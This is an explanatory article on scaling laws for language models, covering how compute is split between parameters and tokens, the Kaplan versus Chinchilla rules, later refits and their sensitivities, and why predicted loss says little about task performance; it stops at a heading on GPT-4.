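# Scaling laws as a way to allocate resources in AI development: what they predict, what they omit, and where evaluation comes in

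## How a scaling law divides a training budget

A scaling law is a curve that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers fit the curve to a series of small training runs and use it to estimate the error of a much larger run. For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the resources are the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from and the computation used in training. The error is usually the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

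Developers care about these curves because the largest training run is expensive. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), they can typically train a model on that scale only once, and they know in advance how many chips they have and for how long, which fixes the amount of computation. They can use a scaling law to decide, before the run starts, how to divide that computation between a bigger model and more text. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, reports that developers rely heavily on these laws for crucial training decisions, and that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the conclusion.

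A scaling law turns part of model development into an allocation problem in which developers minimise predicted loss within a training budget. It is less clear how they will make decisions that loss does not inform, such as whether the model should be better at writing code or at answering medical questions. Those decisions call for tests on tasks, and a development process centred on predicted loss may leave less room for such tests.

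### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and training changes them to improve the model's predictions. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Training text is split into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and D is the number of training tokens. *Training compute*, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

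For a standard dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute (C) is related to the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) by C ≈ 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived this rule in an early OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by counting operations. The model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, so a prediction takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about another 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for the run. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

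Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The same compute could train a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with half a billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. Choosing among these options requires a measure of how good each resulting model would be, which the compute calculation doesn't provide.

### What the loss measures

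At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over a *validation set*, which is text that the developer kept out of training.

Suppose the validation text contains "Seven times eight is equal to 56", and consider only the last four tokens, with invented probabilities:

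| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| equal | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 56 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The losses add up to 4.61, and their average is 1.15. Some researchers prefer to quote the *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the loss (Chang, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, university lecture slides), so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is about 3.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among roughly three tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

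If further training doubles the probability of "56" from 0.10 to 0.20, the average loss falls by 0.17. Doubling the probability of "equal" from 0.25 to 0.50 lowers it by the same amount, even though the first change is an improvement in arithmetic and the second is a better guess about phrasing.

### Power laws and diminishing returns

In a scaling law, the loss usually follows a *power law*. The reducible loss, which is the part that training can remove, is proportional to 1/X^a, where X is the resource and a is a fixed exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the resource leaves 10^−0.1, or about 79%, of the reducible loss, and a hundred times leaves 63%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the resource (2^10 = 1,024). Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each gain is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much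 additional resource.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) interprets diminishing returns to mean that each further unit of progress takes more compute than the last. Lu notes that the compute in the formula is an abstract count of operations, which excludes the time, electricity and hardware each operation requires. Lu argues that repeated efficiency gains in these areas have kept further progress along the curve practical.

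The regularity is older than today's language models. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each training set into samples that roughly doubled in size and searched for the best model at each size, using about 50 years of processor time. Error fell as a power law of training set size in every domain. Theory had mostly suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35, and error fell slowest for word-level language models. Better architectures lowered the error curve without making it steeper.

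The power law had limits at both ends. Image classifiers with fewer than about 25 training images per class did no better than guessing, and with enough data the group expected error to reach an irreducible floor, though none of its real applications did. The measured rate of improvement also depended on the metric, even on one task. For image classification, the exponent was 0.31 when the model's first guess had to be right and 0.49 when the right object only had to be among its top five guesses.

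Hestness and colleagues measured how error changed with the amount of data, increasing model size to suit. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) put data and model size into one formula, with a power-law term for each, a constant, and an adjustment for models still at the level of guessing. They fitted it to configurations with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the full data, then predicted the error of larger ones. The predictions deviated from the measured error by an average of 4.5% on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and 0.5% on WikiText-103, a body of Wikipedia text. Because training compute grows with the product of model size and data, they also solved for the pair that reaches a given error with the smallest product. This minimises the budget for a fixed error, whereas the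 allocation problem minimises error for a fixed budget.

### Deriving the compute-optimal split

The formula most later work uses comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. For example, several words could reasonably follow "her favourite colour is". Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains this minimum with a standard identity, in which the loss equals the uncertainty in the text itself plus the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce only the distance.

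The term A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters does worse than the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. To estimate the five constants, researchers train many models with different N and D, record the losses, and fit the formula to them.

A developer with budget C wants the N and D that make L as small as possible while 6ND = C. The budget fixes D once N is chosen, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this gives the loss as a function of N alone:

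L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third rises, because every extra parameter uses up compute that could have gone to tokens. The minimum is where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls when the developer makes the model larger by a small percentage. The right side measures how much it falls with the same percentage of extra data. Under a fixed budget, 1% more of one means about 1% less of the other. If the left side were larger, the developer could lower the loss by moving compute from data to parameters. If the right side were larger, the developer could do the reverse. The two sides are therefore equal at the best split.

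Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N yields:

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). So the compute-optimal model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the number of tokens in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to one, as they must if the product ND is to keep pace with the budget.

The exponent for data, β, is in the numerator of the rule for model size because, when β is large, a modest amount of extra text is enough to shrink the data term, and most of the new compute can go to parameters. If α = β, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so with a hundred times more compute, both should be ten times larger. If α is twice β, a thousand times more compute should go to a model ten times larger, trained on a hundred times more text. The practical advice therefore depends on the fitted exponents,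 and the two best-known studies, by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues, led to different advice.

Substituting the optimal N and D into the formula gives loss as a function of compute alone, L(C) = E + K/C^κ, where K is a constant and κ = αβ/(α+β). The exponent κ is smaller than both α and β because extra compute goes toward increasing both parameters and data. If α and β are both 0.2, κ is 0.1.

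The loss is also fairly flat around the best split. Take α = β = 0.3 for illustration. Doubling the model and halving the data, starting from the best split, raises the reducible loss by about 2%, which 15% more compute would offset. Being off by a factor of four in each direction raises it by about 9%, which would take 75% more compute to offset. Developers often have other reasons to want a smaller model, and they can have one with little increase in loss, at least within this range. *Compute-optimal* refers only to the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and it ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. Many developers therefore *overtrain*, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than the formula recommends, so that each answer is cheaper to produce.

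### Forecasting a loss, choosing a split, forecasting ability

People often conflate three uses of scaling laws: forecasting the loss of a planned run, choosing how to spend a budget, and forecasting what the finished model will be able to do.

Predicting the best loss at a given level of compute requires only the curve L(C). Choosing how to split that compute between model size N and training data D requires the two-variable formula L(N, D) and a wider set of experiments. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), a study of how to run such experiments with less compute, requires near-best losses across a broad range of pairs of N and D to recover L(N, D), including pairs well away from the best split.

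A formula that is good for choosing the ratio of N to D can still be poor at predicting the loss of much larger runs. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) refitted the formula to data from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. When fitted to a full set of runs, it described them well, including the largest. When they fitted it only to runs that used less compute and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to fifty times more, the predictions were worse, and they worsened further as the gap grew. Li and Maddison note that the formula was intended for choosing the ratio of N to D. They propose a replacement that also accounts for batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments), and in their experiments it predicted loss better across gaps of up to a thousandfold.

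The recommended split might be right even when the predicted loss is wrong, one reason being that the loss floor E does not appear in the solutions for N and D. If the other four constants are right, a fit that sets the floor too high will overestimate every loss but still recommend the same model. In practice, this only partly protects the split, because an error in the floor tends to distort the fitted exponents too.

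Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how robust the split is to errors in parameter counts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found three ways to read the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, which differed by up to 15.2%, but the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changed between them. They then introduced errors deliberately. Multiplying every model's size by the same factor mostly changes A and not the exponents, so the ratio shifts by a constant but does not drift as budgets grow. Adding the same number to every model's size does more harm, because it distorts small models more than large ones and so changes α. This second error can arise in practice when researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

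L(C) and L(N, D) are not enough for the third use, predicting what a model will be able to do. A developer must also establish separately how loss relates to performance on tasks. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues called for research into whether lower loss would improve performance on relevant language tasks, and warned that the smooth decline in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. The usual tool for answering such questions is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

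### Why developers predict the loss

Developers want capable models, but they started by predicting loss rather than benchmark scores, partly because training already works by reducing the loss on the training text. Kaplan and colleagues adopted the same measure as their "principal performance metric". It needs no graders or specially written questions. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their laws to the training loss, smoothed over neighbouring steps, instead of using a separate test. Their models hardly ever saw the same text twice, so this was a fair estimate of the loss on new text.

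Loss is also a precise measurement. Kaplan and colleagues set aside about 660 million tokens for testing, each of which contributes a value. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller, but it is still much larger than a typical benchmark's. On a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which can exceed the difference between two similar training recipes.

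Loss is useful for extrapolation mainly because it improves measurably even among models too small to do anything useful. Kaplan and colleagues found a regular trend in loss across six orders of magnitude in model size. Many benchmark scores do not improve this steadily. If a task counts as solved only when the model gets twenty tokens in a row right, with the same chance of success on each, a model with 80% accuracy per token solves it about 1% of the time. At 90% it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 95% about 36%. Over the same range, the loss on those tokens roughly halves at each step, from 0.22 to 0.11 to 0.05. A researcher with only the weaker models would see a steadily falling loss and a score close to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues similarly noted that when designs are compared at small scale, their ranking carries little information once the models perform no better than random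 guessing.

Researchers can work around this problem with a *proxy metric*, a measure that stands in for the benchmark score and is smoother or takes less compute. They often use the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, because it can rise long before the model starts answering correctly. A proxy is more closely related to the task than average loss is, but researchers still have to show that it tracks the benchmark score.

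All this favours predictability over *task coverage*, the extent to which the tests that guide development represent what people will use the model for. Extrapolating from small models requires a measure that already changes predictably across small models. This tends to exclude tasks that only large models can do, which may be the ones that justify building a large model. Loss adds another bias because it weights abilities by how many tokens they affect in the validation text. The answer to the multiplication was one token in four in the earlier example, but such tokens are far rarer in ordinary prose.

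Lower loss is decent evidence that a model has improved broadly at predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text as well as on text like their training data, and it fell nearly in parallel on all of them. Such broad improvement is plausibly worth having when nobody can list every future use. But these results are evidence only about predicting text, because loss was the measure for every collection. Later work has also found that the choice of validation text can change which model looks best.

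The alternative is an *evaluation-driven choice*, in which the developer compares scores on tasks instead of predicted losses. For example, a developer might train two models on different mixtures of web pages and computer code, test both on programming and reading comprehension, and keep the mixture that gives better scores, even if it also gives a higher loss. This requires models good enough to score above chance, or a proxy that works for weaker models, so each comparison tends to take more compute than a comparison of losses. The largest run happens only once, so the developer has no second model of that size to compare it with.

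## GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla: choosing model size by predicted loss

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, compared two language models trained with about the same compute. They had trained Gopher, their largest run, with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They then trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, because their scaling law predicted that this split would give a lower loss. The comparison tested both their law and an older one, published by Kaplan and colleagues two years earlier, which favoured models even larger than Gopher.

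### The 2020 rule

The 2020 experiments used models that are small by later standards. Kaplan and colleagues varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training set from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. The count of model size excluded the *embedding* parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers for the rest of the network to process. The trend lines were cleaner without them.

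When only the number of parameters N or the amount of data D limited performance, the loss was proportional to 1/N^0.076 or 1/D^0.095, respectively. When compute C was allocated optimally, the loss was proportional to 1/C^0.050. Doubling the number of parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. These formulas describe the whole loss, with no separate term for an irreducible part, so their exponents are not directly comparable with α and β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which apply only to the reducible part.

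The shape of the model mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. This makes allocation much simpler, because a developer who can ignore shape has only N and D left to choose. Even a 3% excess in loss matters, though, because with a compute exponent of 0.050, removing it takes about 80% more compute.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". They recommended increasing model size in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the compute budget, and the number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.27. With a hundred times more compute, a developer would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as many tokens. They favored size because larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens. Reaching that loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping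 early, at about 10% above the loss it would eventually have reached. This took 65% less compute than training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, and used a model 2.7 times as large.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also pointed out that its rule for dividing compute between model size and training text had to fail at some scale. The rule adds text so slowly as compute grows that the loss it predicts eventually falls below the lowest loss achievable with that much text. The paper estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. That was far beyond the paper's own experiments, but OpenAI came within a factor of ten of that scale with GPT-3 later in 2020.

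### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. It had about 117 times as many parameters as the largest model in the scaling experiments and was trained on about 13 times as much text as their largest training set contained. Most of the growth was in model size, in line with the rule.

GPT-3 did not exactly follow the rule from Kaplan and colleagues. Its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND estimate. At that budget and their recommended batch size, their fitted constants give a model of about 310 billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens. GPT-3 was smaller and trained on more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that researchers usually depart from the rule in this direction because of hardware limits. The rule seems to have guided the general approach more than the exact model size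 and token count.

After GPT-3, other developers built models up to three times as large but trained them on no more text. Hoffmann and colleagues list Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, Gopher with 280 billion and 300 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion and 270 billion.

A curve of this kind encourages large investments. Extending the 2020 curve to GPT-3's budget gives a loss of about 1.8 per token on text like that of the original experiments. A developer who trusts the curve has a fairly narrow estimate of the loss a run will reach, even when the run is a hundred times larger than any before it. Without the curve, the developer would be risking the money without knowing whether scale still helps at all.

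However, a developer can use a scaling law to predict only the loss that a given budget will buy, not the model's performance on particular tasks. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth decline in loss to economic growth, which is also smooth in aggregate and doesn't reveal the particular technologies behind it. In the results that Hoffmann and colleagues compiled, GPT-3's standing against the larger Gopher varied by task. GPT-3 was about level with Gopher at picking the sensible continuation of a short passage (78.9% against 79.2%), well ahead on trivia questions posed without worked examples (64.3% against 52.8%), and far behind on yes-or-no questions about a text (60.5% against 79.3%). Some of this variation may come from differences in how the two laboratories posed the questions. Still, nobody could have predicted this pattern of scores from a loss curve, and it would matter to a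 company planning a product.

### Three estimates from 400 models

Hoffmann and colleagues asked the allocation question again with larger models. They trained more than 400, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They also changed how the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was set. Developers usually shrink it on a schedule that spans the whole of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, but Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the number of tokens in each run, after finding that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly raised the final loss.

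"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, estimated the best split of compute between model size and training tokens in three ways. One used the full training curves. The researchers trained each model size for four different lengths, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The model sizes and token counts of these runs both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

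In another method, they fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and at each one trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The final losses formed a valley when plotted against model size, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest had seen too little text. They fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and drew a line through the nine lowest points. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens.

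They also fitted the five-constant formula for L(N, D) to all the final losses at once, which gave exponents of 0.46 and 0.54.

All three results are far from 0.73 and 0.27, so a developer with more compute should increase model size and training text in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on a different collection of web text and on computer code, and found exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. In a direct comparison at 10^21 operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized by their rule finished with a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized by the 2020 rule.

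Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10^23 operations, about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. Extrapolating a fitted line that far magnifies small errors in its slope, so it matters how closely the three estimates agree at Gopher's budget.

### The split at Gopher's budget

The formula can be worked through by hand. Hoffmann and colleagues print the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With C = 5.76 × 10^23, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22, and the solution for the best split gives:

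G = (0.34 × 406.4 / (0.28 × 410.7))^(1/0.62) ≈ 1.345

N = 1.345 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4516 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10

D = 9.6 × 10^22 / N ≈ 3.0 × 10^12

So the recommended model has about 32 billion parameters and trains on about 3 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues give 40 billion parameters for this method. Rounding is enough to explain the difference. Exponents of 0.3375 and 0.2825, which also round to 0.34 and 0.28, give 39 billion. This far beyond the data, a change in the third decimal place of an exponent changes the recommended size by billions of parameters.

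Rounding does not explain why the formula recommends a much smaller model than the other two methods, which gave 67 billion and 63 billion parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind the original fit and found that the published formula did not match the data. The published uncertainty was also implausibly small. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, while their fixed-budget method, on largely the same models, gave a range of 0.462 to 0.534.

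The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, the same calculation gives G ≈ 0.120 and an exponent of 0.5126, and the best model has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens. This agrees with the other two methods. The table lists all the estimates for the same budget, alongside the two models DeepMind built.

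| Basis | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule | 485 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gopher, as built | 280 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Training curves | 67 | 1.5 | 22 |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 63 | 1.4 | 22 |
| Formula, as reported | 40 | 2.4 | 60 |
| Formula, from the printed constants | 32 | 3.0 | 93 |
| Formula, refitted in 2024 | 72 | 1.3 | 18 |
| Chinchilla, as built | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |

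DeepMind concluded from predicted loss that the best size lay between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and built Chinchilla at the top of that range. Hoffmann and colleagues cite two practical reasons for choosing the larger end, the supply of text and computational efficiency. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter later became a rule of thumb among developers.

The disagreement between 32 and 72 billion parameters makes little difference to the predicted loss. By either set of constants, the model that the other set recommends has a loss only about 0.007 above the best possible. The difference is larger when measured in compute, since offsetting it would take 20% to 25% more. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar for their own law, in which models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The gap between the 2020 rule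 and all the later estimates matters much more. If the printed formula is right, a model with 485 billion parameters would have a loss 0.085 above the best, and a run that split its compute well between model size and training data could match it with about a seventh of the compute.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

The printed formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, a gap of about 0.06. The refitted constants reduce the gap to about 0.03. In testing, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test documents, and had a lower perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles (7.16 against 7.75). Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution about these results because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test documents.

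They put more weight on benchmarks. The best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers, Gopher averaged 54.4% and Chinchilla 65.1%. On reading-comprehension questions from secondary-school exams, Gopher scored 71.6% and Chinchilla 82.3%.

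The comparison was not perfectly controlled. By the 6ND estimate, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher. DeepMind had also changed the tokenizer, the mixture of training text and the *optimiser*, the procedure that works out each adjustment to the parameters. In separate tests on smaller models, the new optimiser alone improved the loss. Some of the gain therefore did not come from the split, and with only two models at this scale nobody can say how much. But the result that most needed explaining was that a model a quarter of Gopher's size could even match it, and Chinchilla performed considerably better than Gopher.

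A gap of 0.06 in loss can go with nearly 8 points on an exam partly because even small reductions in loss take a lot of compute at this scale. By the printed formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute Gopher used. By the refitted constants, it would have needed about half. The gap therefore corresponds to a factor of two to four in compute, and it would be surprising if that made no difference to exam results.

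Loss and exam scores are only loosely related, as a comparison with GPT-3 shows. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on the same number of tokens and differed only moderately in size, and the printed formula predicts losses just 0.009 apart. Yet GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, 16 points below Gopher. The predicted drop in loss from Gopher to Chinchilla is about six times larger, but the gain in MMLU score was only half as many points. The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's data, so it may not hold for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on different text. That difference in text probably also explains the gap in scores, because a formula in N and D has no term for what the text is about.

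Results on individual subjects varied just as much, although the only prediction was of lower loss. Chinchilla improved on Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It gained 19 points in human sexuality and 18 in conceptual physics, but did not improve in machine learning. It did worse in college mathematics (32% against 37%), econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. The college mathematics test has only 100 questions, so a five-point drop could be chance. The evidence for a weakness in formal reasoning is mixed. Two of the four BIG-bench tasks on which Chinchilla did worse were mathematical induction and logical arguments, but it gained 8 points in high-school mathematics and 6 in abstract algebra.

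Direct forecasts of the scores were not accurate either. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla had passed both figures by March 2022.

Some properties hardly changed as loss fell, and others improved unevenly, so developers who care about them have to test for them. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted passages from each model and rated them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a difference they considered negligible. They concluded that the toxicity of unprompted text is largely independent of how well a model predicts text. On a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, Chinchilla improved over Gopher by 8.3 points for female pronouns and 9.2 for neutral ones, but by only 3.2 for male ones.

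Chinchilla's developers chose 70 billion parameters from predicted loss, without using benchmarks, and benchmark results later confirmed the choice. If Chinchilla had lost to Gopher on most tasks, developers would have had good reason to stop using loss as a guide to size. Choosing the size by benchmark would have meant training several models at Gopher's budget and comparing their scores. No one could have afforded that, so using loss for this decision did not replace a practical evaluation.

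For Chinchilla, DeepMind took a somewhat larger share of the training text from books, and a smaller share from its own collection of web pages, than it had for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues say they made this change because they needed more tokens. Their stated reason does not address whether more books would make the model better at the tasks people care about, a question that much smaller models could have helped to answer. The case lends some support to the worry that a focus on allocation crowds out evaluation, though only for a small adjustment to the mixture.

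### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 mainly on learning-rate schedules. If the schedule is set for a long run, the learning rate is still high partway through, so the loss there is worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved. Using these mid-run losses therefore makes short training look less effective than it is. They thought this had led Kaplan and colleagues to conclude that model size should grow faster than data. They also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relation between compute and the best loss bends slightly, so a line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones.

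Later work has mostly explained the discrepancy by the small models rather than the schedule. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), attribute much of it to leaving out embedding parameters while experimenting at small scale. When they simulated the Chinchilla study under those two conditions, they got biased exponents.

The number of embedding parameters is the vocabulary size times the width of the model. One of the smallest models in the 2020 study had two layers and a width of 128, which makes about 0.4 million ordinary parameters and 6.4 million embedding parameters. One of the largest had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which makes about 1.5 billion ordinary parameters and only 80 million embedding parameters. Between the two, the total number of parameters grows about 230-fold, but it appears to grow 3,750-fold if the embeddings are left out. Leaving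 them out makes the best model size appear to grow very fast with compute, because small models look far smaller than they are. The distinction hardly matters among models the size of GPT-3, but the slope fitted to smaller models is already wrong.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 rule in experiments on two open collections of web text and identified three causes of the difference. One is again how compute was counted. The 2020 estimate left out the network's last layer, which turns its output into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary and accounts for much of the compute in a small model but little in a large one.

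Another cause is the length of the *warm-up*, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or roughly 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should train on only 1 billion tokens, so its training would end during the warm-up. Short runs of small models therefore perform worse than they could. This makes a tiny model trained on plenty of text seem the best choice at a small budget, and the best model size then seems to rise steeply as budgets grow.

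The third cause is that the best optimiser settings depend on scale, so using the same settings throughout puts some model sizes at a disadvantage. After correcting all three causes, Porian and colleagues obtained excellent agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues' law. They also found that careful learning rate decay was not essential to this agreement, which counts against the explanation Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured.

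Each of these errors was modest within the range of the 2020 experiments, where the loss curves looked smooth and fitted well. They became important when developers extended the slope to compute budgets thousands of times larger. The good fit to small runs didn't reveal the distortion, because the distortion was itself smooth and regular. Comparing two models trained with the same compute exposed it.

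### How sensitive the fits remain

Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes scaling laws as fundamentally about how to divide compute between model size (N) and training data (D). Recent checks suggest that the method works reasonably well for this purpose if the experiments behind the fit are well designed.

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter held under the different parameter counts that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, but the fit changed considerably when they introduced deliberate errors. They added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters from every model, the smallest of which had 42 million, and the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. The data exponent β did not change systematically. If β is about 0.37, as in the 2024 refit, the exponent for model size then ranges from about 0.65 down to 0.43. A consistent counting mistake, such as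 one involving embedding parameters, can therefore shift the exponent by most of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 rules, even if it matters only for the smallest models.

The fixed-budget method, now the most widely used of the three, has a subtler problem. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek among the method's users. The researchers applied the method to artificial losses they had generated from a known formula, without noise. It recovered the right answer when the exponents α and β were equal, but gave the wrong model size at every budget when they differed.

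The error comes from fitting a parabola to the loss curve. A parabola is symmetrical, but the loss curve is symmetrical around its minimum only if the parameter term and the data term change at the same rate. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the parabola's lowest point is slightly to one side of the true minimum. The shift is the same proportion at every budget, so the exponents are correct but the recommended sizes are all wrong by the same factor. With the published Chinchilla constants, the error is only 0.3% if the researchers sample models between half and twice the best size, but about 4% if they sample from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size.

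Errors of 4% are harmless, but real experiments produce larger ones because researchers do not know in advance where the valley is and often sample more models on one side of it than on the other. Czech and colleagues extracted the published data points from the scaling experiments for Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, and used them to compare the parabola method with a direct fit of the five-constant formula. At Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. Czech and colleagues estimate that this would waste 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. Nearly all of the waste disappeared when they removed the budgets at which the sampled models were badly off-centre or the valley was too shallow to locate.

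An error of 60% in the amount of text wastes only 6.5% of the compute. Loss changes little near the best allocation, which may be why developers have been able to rely on imperfect fits for so long. The waste grows when α and β are far apart, which is more common for models that handle images or sound as well as text. In simulations based on two such models, Czech and colleagues put the waste at 8% and 10%. They recommend fitting the whole formula directly and show that this method's reputation for being unstable is largely undeserved. The 2024 refit shows that it can still go wrong when researchers carry it out badly.

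Even a carefully fitted scaling law is not universal. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* that a fitted law depends on the range of compute and the particular models sampled, so very large models yield a different law from small ones. Developers who use a published ratio therefore assume that their data, architecture and budget resemble those of the original study. They often cannot check this assumption. Of the 51 papers in a 2025 survey of scaling-law research, only 28 described their curve-fitting method, 19 released their analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or saved models that another team would need to repeat the fit.

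## GPT-4: forecasting a loss and a coding score before training

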